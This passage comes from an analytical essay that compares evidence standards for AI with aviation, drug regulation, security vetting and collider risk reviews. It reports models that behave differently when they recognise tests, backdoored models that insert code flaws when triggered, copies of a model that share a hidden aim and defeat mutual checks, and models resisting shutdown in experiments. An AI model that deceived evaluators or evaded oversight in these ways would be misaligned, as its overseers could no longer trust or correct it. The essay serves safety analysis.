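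The faulty premise was that people will notice when something goes wrong and step in soon enough, and an argument for deploying an AI system could easily rest on the same assumption about its supervisor. The regulator could at least take the product out of service. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, and the aircraft was still grounded 18 months later. Before the MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. At the direction of Congress, the agency now also stresses in its guidance that manufacturers should document how quickly pilots respond to failures.

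### Medicines without mechanisms

Drug regulators require much less theory than aviation regulators and rely much more on experiment. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to supply "substantial evidence" that it works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, by qualified experts, from which other experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually taken this to mean two successful trials, although since 1997 it has been allowed to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The company must also show that the drug is safe enough for its purpose, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

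In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The groups then differ only by luck and by the drug, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. By the usual convention, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in both of two independent trials.

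This reasoning doesn't depend on how the drug works. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane explained its action in 1971. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still argue about why it helps. A company may tell the FDA that a drug's mechanism is unknown, and this will appear on the label.

Doctors have good reason to trust trials over explanations. In the 1980s they knew that heart attack survivors with irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. It was plausible that these drugs would prevent deaths, and doctors commonly prescribed them. In a trial called CAST, researchers then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. Sixty-three people died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo.

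The philosopher Alex John London drew on this kind of history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Some doctors and ethicists had wanted hospitals to prefer AI systems that could explain their diagnoses, even if less accurate. London replied that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain, and is right to do so, because its theories about causes are often incomplete or mistaken. He argued that a system proven accurate in careful tests serves patients better than a less accurate one that gives satisfying explanations.

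This is a persuasive answer to people who want to understand everything before using anything. But London attached a condition that admirers of the argument sometimes leave out: regulators should confine each system to the tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate. That is practical for software that reads X-rays but much harder for a general-purpose model, whose users think of new tasks every day. Accuracy is also a different property from good motives. An X-ray reader's accuracy on last year's scans is good evidence of its accuracy on next year's, as long as the machines and the patients stay much the same. A model's record of helpful answers is weaker evidence of what it would do with powers it has never had.

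### Three thousand patients

Trials are also much better at showing that a drug works than at showing that it never kills. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new medicine and none develops liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could develop liver failure without contradicting the trial.

Something close to this happened with troglitazone, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997. About 2,500 patients had taken it in trials. Some had shown signs of liver damage but none had suffered liver failure, which ruled out only failure rates above about one in 800. Once the drug was on sale, doctors began to report cases of liver failure, and the FDA had received more than 90 such reports by the time the maker withdrew it in 2000.

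Doctors noticed those cases because sudden liver failure is rare. They would be much less likely to notice a drug that caused extra heart attacks, since so many people have heart attacks anyway. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999, and millions of people had used it by the time the company withdrew it in 2004. The withdrawal followed a trial of about 2,600 people, which found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking the drug and 26 among those on placebo.

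Approval of a medicine is therefore provisional. Companies must report serious side effects to the FDA, which can require further studies, add warnings or push a drug off the market. Regulators accept that some patients will be harmed after approval and rely on finding out in time to protect the others. That is reasonable for medicines because a drug harms its users one by one and pharmacies can stop dispensing it. It would work poorly for an AI system whose first serious failure could affect everyone, or that people could keep copying after its maker withdrew it.

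### Accidents, motives and delay

This history gives considerable support to people who think the bar for AI is too high. Both standards grew out of disasters. Congress passed the 1938 law on drug safety after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. It added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft depended on a record of crashes. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so any number for AI would be closer to a guess.

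In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times*, in remarks carried by Today in the Markets, that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented such aircraft. He thought debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In a later version of the analogy, quoted in the Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he added that it would have been difficult to make long-haul jets safe before the turbojet existed. He has not opposed every rule, however, and according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he expected AI tools used in industries such as pharmaceuticals to have to follow the strict regulations already in force there.

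LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have written good safety rules for jets. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal of the cabin. An inspector in the 1920s would not have known to look for that. But governments were regulating aircraft before there were jets. In 1926, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which had federal officials license pilots and certify aircraft. When the Comets failed, British officials could withdraw the type's certificate. The comparison is also out of date, because it depends on there being nothing yet to inspect, and companies now sell models that carry out long tasks on their own.

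Neither standard concerns motives, which also supports the objectors. The FAA asks what an aircraft will do when a part breaks, and the FDA asks what happens to patients. Both regulators want a positive argument from the maker, which is the third of the four demands. Boeing and Merck never had to verify motives, so the standards for aircraft and medicines can't justify requiring AI developers to do so.

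Caution also kills people, because patients die while the FDA holds back drugs that would save them. Nobody can name these patients, whereas officials who approve a dangerous drug can expect a scandal, so they have reason to be too slow. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what the standard of proof should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which soon kills most patients, they would accept roughly a 25 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent. For some less deadly diseases, they would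 be stricter than the FDA.

Their result is a good argument against setting a single bar for all products, and it favours faster approval where delay is deadly and the harm from mistakes is limited. AI that could find new treatments would be valuable for the same reason. But under the same calculation, the bar rises with the harm a wrong approval could do, and a wrong approval in medicine has never put the whole population at risk.

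### Who has to make the case

Makers of aircraft and medicines have to produce the evidence that their products are safe, and a missing answer counts against them. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept telling the company that its application was inadequate. She had no proof that the drug caused birth defects and didn't need any. If an AI developer may release a model unless somebody else shows that it is dangerous, the developer has a lighter burden than a drug company, whatever standard of proof applies. On the question of who must produce the evidence, people who want governments to regulate AI like aviation are asking for ordinary treatment.

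Supporters of requiring proof of motives can also argue that AI systems call for more evidence than aircraft or medicines because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A wing bends the same way in a test rig as in a storm of the same force, and a drug has the same effect on the liver whether or not the patient is in a trial. The rule of three can be used to reason from n trials to later use only if the trials are a fair sample of that use, and AI systems that recognise tests may not meet this condition.

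Ordinary products have also occasionally behaved differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed every official test for years, and researchers began to uncover the fraud only when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

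## Vetting people for positions of trust

Aircraft and medicines have no motives, so the critics' best comparison is with people. Governments put officials in charge of armies, secrets and money without establishing their motives. If nobody can verify the motives of a general or a finance minister, it seems unfair to require a developer to verify an AI system's motives before the system can be used.

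The critics are right that attempts to read people's motives work badly, and that institutions rely on rules that limit the damage one person with bad motives can do. The comparison with vetting people therefore supports their argument only if similar rules would also limit the damage an AI system could do.

### How a security clearance works

About four million people in the United States hold security clearances, which let them see classified information. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, much of it covering the past seven or ten years. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records. For the higher clearances, they also interview the applicant and acquaintances such as neighbours and former colleagues. An adjudicator then weighs the findings under 13 headings, including allegiance,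 foreign influence, finances and alcohol. Agencies used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years but now rely more on continuous checks of records.

The adjudicator has no direct evidence of what the applicant wants and infers it from past conduct, assuming that someone who has told the truth and kept the rules for ten years will probably continue to do so. The adjudicator also looks for pressures that could turn a loyal person, such as heavy debts or relatives living under a hostile government.

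An applicant for a security clearance carries the burden of proof. An agency may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and its adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the applicant. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance. Most applicants succeed because investigators find nothing alarming, which is closer to an AI system passing its tests than to having its motives verified. Presidents and members of Congress need no clearance, because winning an election entitles them to see classified information.

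### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies add a polygraph test, in which a machine records the applicant's heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from the charts whether the applicant is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a National Research Council committee of scientists, reviews the evidence for this method. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, requested the review.

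The National Research Council committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. With that index, a randomly chosen liar's chart would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person's nine times out of ten. The figure was generous, since the median in laboratory studies was 0.86 and the committee thought such studies overstated how well polygraphs work in practice. Examiners also have to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails, and the committee worked out the results for two thresholds. The odds in the last two rows are calculated from the committee's counts.

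| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

With the setting that spares loyal staff, the examiners classify more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly. But a manager who declared all 10,000 loyal without testing anyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of them. Passing the test also lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Loyal employees outnumber spies so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are spies. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect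 tests, but they usually have a better test for patients who test positive. The committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

Real spies might pass more often than the imaginary ones, because people can learn to alter every response the machine measures. The committee also estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which examiners could ask whether somebody had taken a particular file. In screening, examiners have to ask vaguer questions about a whole career.

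The National Research Council noted that most American police departments use polygraphs when hiring. In these tests, the examiner has to predict future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. Someone who lied about taking drugs may or may not be more likely to sell secrets, and the Council found no explicit theory connecting the two, let alone a tested one. Predicting what an AI system would do with new powers from how it behaved without them requires the same sort of theory.

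The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The tests might still deter spies or prompt confessions if people believed in them, although the committee found no evidence that a real polygraph prompts more confessions than a dummy machine. Stephen Fienberg, the committee's chairman, warned at a news conference covered by CBS News that overconfidence in polygraphs could lead officials to neglect other safeguards, such as periodic security reviews. The Energy Department kept the polygraph but cut the number of employees subject to it from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

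### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had worked at the agency for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He betrayed most of the agency's important Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. He was afraid of taking a polygraph test, and his Soviet handlers advised him just to relax. He passed tests in 1986 and 1991.

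Ames was in debt after a divorce when he began spying in 1985, so even a perfect reading of his motives when the CIA hired him might have been useless by then. His spending was better evidence. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and he drove a Jaguar to work. Investigators eventually compared his bank records with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that large deposits had followed the meetings. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

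### Managing without known motives

James Madison wrote in 1788 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He wanted to divide power among officials whose ambitions would check one another. Legislators control the money that ministers spend, judges can overrule both, and voters can dismiss a government without proving what its members intended.

Smaller institutions use the same approach. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Many banks make employees take two weeks' holiday in a row so that a colleague has to run their accounts, which tends to expose any fraud that needs daily attention. Auditors also check the books of people nobody suspects. Someone willing to steal may still behave well for fear of losing their job or going to prison.

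An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, which makes the checks weakest in one of the places where they matter most. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Critics of a high bar for AI can cite this as a strong example of people accepting unverified motives when the stakes are enormous. But it is a poor precedent, because many people who have studied the arrangement are alarmed by it and would not want to create another post like it.

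Some of these checks carry over to AI. A developer can restrict what a system can access, keep logs and require human approval for important actions. It can also let embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company, examine the system's work. Punishment carries over less well. A company can delete a model, but nobody knows whether the prospect of deletion would make the model behave better or hide its aims more carefully. Removing a model from use works only while people control every copy of it.

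### Whether AI faces a double standard

Philosophers have argued about a closely related comparison, which concerns explaining decisions. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, replied that human decision-makers don't meet that standard either. Their argument has two premises:

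1. Opaque AI systems are, or could easily be, at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people who accept human decisions have no good reason to demand more transparency from AI.

They support the first premise with evidence that the reasons people give are often not what moved them. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant in the first few seconds and later cite the applicant's income. A judge may settle on a fair result and then search for a precedent that allows it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest. Explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons are enough for these people, and nobody asks what their neurons were doing. AI can supply similar explanations. For example, an insurer's software could tell a driver that driving less at night would have led to a cheaper policy.

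People may also overrate how well they understand one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked volunteers how well they understood how a person or an algorithm reached a decision, then had them explain the process step by step. The volunteers' confidence fell further when the decision-maker was human. Emma Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

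People who give reasons often try to live up to them, which counts against the first premise. A manager who tells her staff that she promotes on merit has given them a standard to hold her to, and she may follow it next time. Software that explains an AI system's decisions usually doesn't make the system more likely to follow the stated reasons in later decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues think that the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding, and that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and fair than people. Their argument about punishment is less convincing. Some people say that officials can be less transparent because they risk dismissal or prison. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a machine needs no such incentives, since nothing tempts it to behave badly. That is a reasonable assumption for software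 that prices insurance, but it is in dispute for an advanced AI system.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They start from a premise their opponents share, that important decisions should be as transparent as people can make them at reasonable cost. Engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, and they are more responsible for the design because they chose it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that an explanation in terms of beliefs can leave out what matters. One could say that MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down because it "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply, but investigators needed to know that this "belief" came from a single faulty sensor.

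Their second argument is that describing a system's beliefs and reasons explains the system only if the description helps people predict what it will do. A neural network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Researchers can produce a simpler explanation that sounds sensible, but may have no way to check that it describes what the network computes. Until they can check, they can explain the network only through its design, and people don't ask for that much when explaining one another.

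These arguments are in tension, since one depends on how accessible a network's design is and the other on how little people understand what the network computes. A printout of every number in a frontier model would disclose its inner workings completely, but a reader could predict almost nothing about the model's behaviour from it. The second argument also fits chatbots less well than networks that recognise dogs, because people can predict chatbots fairly well by crediting them with beliefs and goals. The premise about feasibility is the most useful, because if developers can get evidence about an AI system that nobody could get about a person, it is reasonable to ask them for it.

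### Familiar minds and identical copies

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill leaves the first premise unchallenged and disputes the second. He argues that the hidden parts of human minds are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. No human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but an opaque AI system might find some equally strange way to carry out its instructions. AI systems also change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes.

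Hill says he would be just as unwilling to trust new kinds of human who varied as much as AI does. He also thinks the relevant difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had watched it for a long time and found it predictable. His position passes the check for isolated rigor because he names a difference and applies the same rule to people.

Dictators have starved and murdered millions of people, so human minds can't be called safe. But even the worst dictators needed soldiers to obey them and farmers to feed them, and they all grew old. An AI system that could run its own factories would not have these limits. Zerilli and colleagues point out that some people also hold vast power, and that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. But a supreme court has several judges who must persuade one another, and legislators can often change the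 law it applied.

Trusted people also usually have long records. By the time officers become generals, their superiors have watched them for decades and seen how each promotion affected their conduct. A company may release a frontier model within months of training it and replace it within a year. The model may have more conversations in that year than a general has in a lifetime, but few of them will give it a chance to seize anything valuable.

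The biggest problem with comparing AI models to employees is that copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, and one employee's disloyalty doesn't make another's more likely. If a two-person rule pairs employees at random, the chance that both are disloyal is one in a million. If a company instead uses two copies of a model to check each other, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, the chance that both copies have it is still 1 in 1,000.

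In the polygraph example, the 9,990 loyal employees might notice what the ten spies were doing. Ten thousand copies of a model would most likely all be loyal, but if one had a dangerous aim, they all would, and no loyal copy would be left to notice. A company can reduce this risk by pairing models from different developers, though models that learned from similar data may still share faults, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. It can also pair a model with a human, if the human can follow the work and keeps paying attention.

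### Evidence that no recruiter can get

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that AI is easier to shape than people are, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Most children turn out reasonably well, even though parents and teachers have to shape them from the outside, with rewards, punishments and examples. AI developers, by contrast, control everything a model sees and can calculate how to adjust its internal numbers to get the behaviour they want. They can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the model's memory each time, whereas no employer can interview the same candidate 10,000 times without the candidate remembering.

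These advantages put a developer in a better position than a polygraph examiner. The developer can study one model for months, while the examiner screens thousands of strangers once each. A false alarm delays a product rather than wrecking a loyal employee's career, and researchers can follow up a suspicious result with other tests.

But having access to a model's numbers doesn't mean understanding them. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, observes that it might take decades to explain in a satisfying way why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana", while an aircraft's designers could soon explain an oddity in how it flies. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, made a similar objection. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, which called AI a "white box" to mean that developers can adjust a model precisely,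 even if they have no idea how it works inside. That may be a good argument about control, but it doesn't help with verification, because precise adjustment could give a model good motives without giving anybody a way to show that it has them.

Some of the advantages may not last. Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning while they work, as people do. Such a system would change slightly after reading the morning newspaper, so the previous day's experiments might no longer apply to it. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Sam Marks accepted that developers have several advantages with AI that nobody has with people, but he doubted that Belrose and Pope's conclusion would hold for widely deployed systems much smarter than humans.

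Later experiments have supported some of the essay's claims and weakened others. Belrose and Pope expected training to remove any hidden scheming from a model, because the training process could put the same circuitry to better use. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. The models kept doing this after the usual safety training. But Anthropic researchers found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could show when one was about to misbehave. In 2025 they gave another model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

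No one could have run experiments like these on Aldrich Ames, but in each one someone had planted the flaw, so the researchers knew there was something to find. The results don't show that the same methods would detect an aim that arose by accident, or that a model is safe when they detect nothing. Repeating an experiment is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 431* that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the company's Sonnet 4.5 model.

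Belrose and Pope's argument can also be used against critics of a high bar. The easier AI is to inspect, the less a demand for evidence about its motives resembles a ban. Critics who say that AI is more open to inspection than people are cannot consistently call it unreasonable to ask for the results.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

Vetting works as well as it does partly because investigators and applicants have similar minds. An investigator knows from experience what debt, resentment and fear can do to a person, but may have no such knowledge of an AI system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI complicated, alien drives. They expect a superintelligence with such drives would most want a world that humans would consider worthless, and would be able to create it.

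The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safe motives could be stranger than this suggests. He isn't sure that the motives will be so alien, though. Models pick up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on from human writing, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in experiments, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look very odd if people could see them clearly.

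Carlsmith mainly argues that developers need an AI system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one whose ideal world matches humanity's. Whether it refuses depends on how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, how much it fears failing and how content it is with its permitted options. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence could take over with almost no effort or risk, so even slight ambition would be enough. Carlsmith replies that people can restrict a system's opportunities, at least while its abilities are moderate, and its reluctance may then outweigh its ambition.

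Carlsmith wants the reluctance to apply to actions themselves, whatever their results. A person who refuses to lie on principle won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow. Similarly, a model should follow its instructions now even if doing so gets it shut down and it can't follow any later. Its reasons for refusing may be peculiar, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. He compares such a model to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no human would make but is still reliable enough to use.

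Security agencies similarly care whether an officer will turn down a bribe, not whether the officer's idea of a perfect world is correct. If Carlsmith is right, developers would have to verify much less than everything a system wants. That is still difficult, because a system that has to make money without breaking the law has an incentive to look for harmful schemes that the law doesn't cover, and a more capable system will find more of them.

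Carlsmith also concedes that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new situation. A model could therefore have safe motives that nobody can verify. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power, and if people ever have to rely on this, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

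## The first atomic bomb test and the particle colliders

Supporters of a high bar for AI argue that the larger and less reversible a possible loss is, the smaller the chance of it people should accept. Physicists faced the same argument before they tested the first atomic bomb, and again before they switched on new particle colliders.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the heat made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make nearby nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and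 Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that only further experiments could rule this out.

Hans Bethe, another of the group, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, since their electric charges push them apart. He found it "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said that by the first explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite and worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi offered bets that day on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension.

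But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists could not call ignition impossible without such data. Emil Konopinski worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. A fusion fire can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen would fuse, the three men found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

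*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, although no bomb then planned could produce them. The paper also allowed for a "distant" chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

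In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure these reactions. For security reasons, nobody told the scientists directly why the results mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979, two American weapons scientists calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

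The physicists had what amounts to an affirmative case, with a known mechanism, pessimistic assumptions and acknowledged gaps. But they shared it only among themselves, in secret, and ran the test before anyone had measured the most important quantity.

### Compton's "three in a million"

People who want AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe often say that Compton did so before Trinity. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in the magazine *American Weekly*. In Kent's version, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton told Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. But Horgan gives one in three million,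 and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

No known calculation supports any of these figures. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, notes that the 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe and no result from which one could be derived. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, since he seems never to have corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity.

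Silence is weak evidence. If Kent is nonetheless right, the figure shows how much risk one senior scientist thought tolerable in wartime, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk itself. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so by then even the Nazi threat was no longer a reason to take the risk.

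### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some members of the public feared that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but seems to have started a second scare by mentioning strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into the same kind of matter. A third fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light.

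Brookhaven had four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, review all three possibilities. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a strangelet disaster required four things to be true, each unlikely according to theory. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and a collider would have to be able to make small lumps of it that lasted long enough to do harm and carried a negative charge, so that they attracted nuclei.

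They also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. In that time, iron nuclei have struck other iron nuclei there roughly 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

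The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the debris flies on at high speed and might break up before it settles. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave debris almost at rest. To address this, another group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. The group calculated from this that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years was less than two in 100 million. This argument would fail if a strangelet could last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star.

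Jaffe and colleagues thought one could escape any such limit by making unlikely enough assumptions, and they relied mainly on theory. That was reasonable, but it meant the astronomical evidence was less independent of theory than it first appeared.

The Earth's survival is even weaker evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that even in a very dangerous universe, every observer would live on a planet that had survived. They tried to correct for this using the ages of planets. If catastrophes were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that the correction contained a fundamental error, because if disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed.

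The European laboratory CERN faced similar questions about its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), mainly about black holes. Physicists had assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. But some had also proposed using colliders to test that theory, and critics asked whether it was safe to assume the theory was correct. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) argued that cosmic rays had already made more energetic collisions than the LHC would, without destroying the astronomical bodies they struck.

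A paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano that year gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. They first showed that several theories predict that any black holes produced would decay rapidly. If those theories are wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should still carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they lose their charge as well, they must either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime or consume dense stars that astronomers can see are intact.

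### Adrian Kent on acceptable risk

Kent objected to how physicists had decided that an upper limit on the risk from RHIC was low enough. He didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, and wrote that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. But multiplying a limit of two in 100 million by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths, and the review's most cautious limit based on the Moon, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and standard risk analysis treats a small chance of an enormous loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called the multiplication "absurd".

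Some of the physicists' reassurances were plainly wrong. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although their own limit would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. After Kent complained, Jaffe and colleagues removed their reassurances and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent observed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that they had changed their position considerably. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised review.

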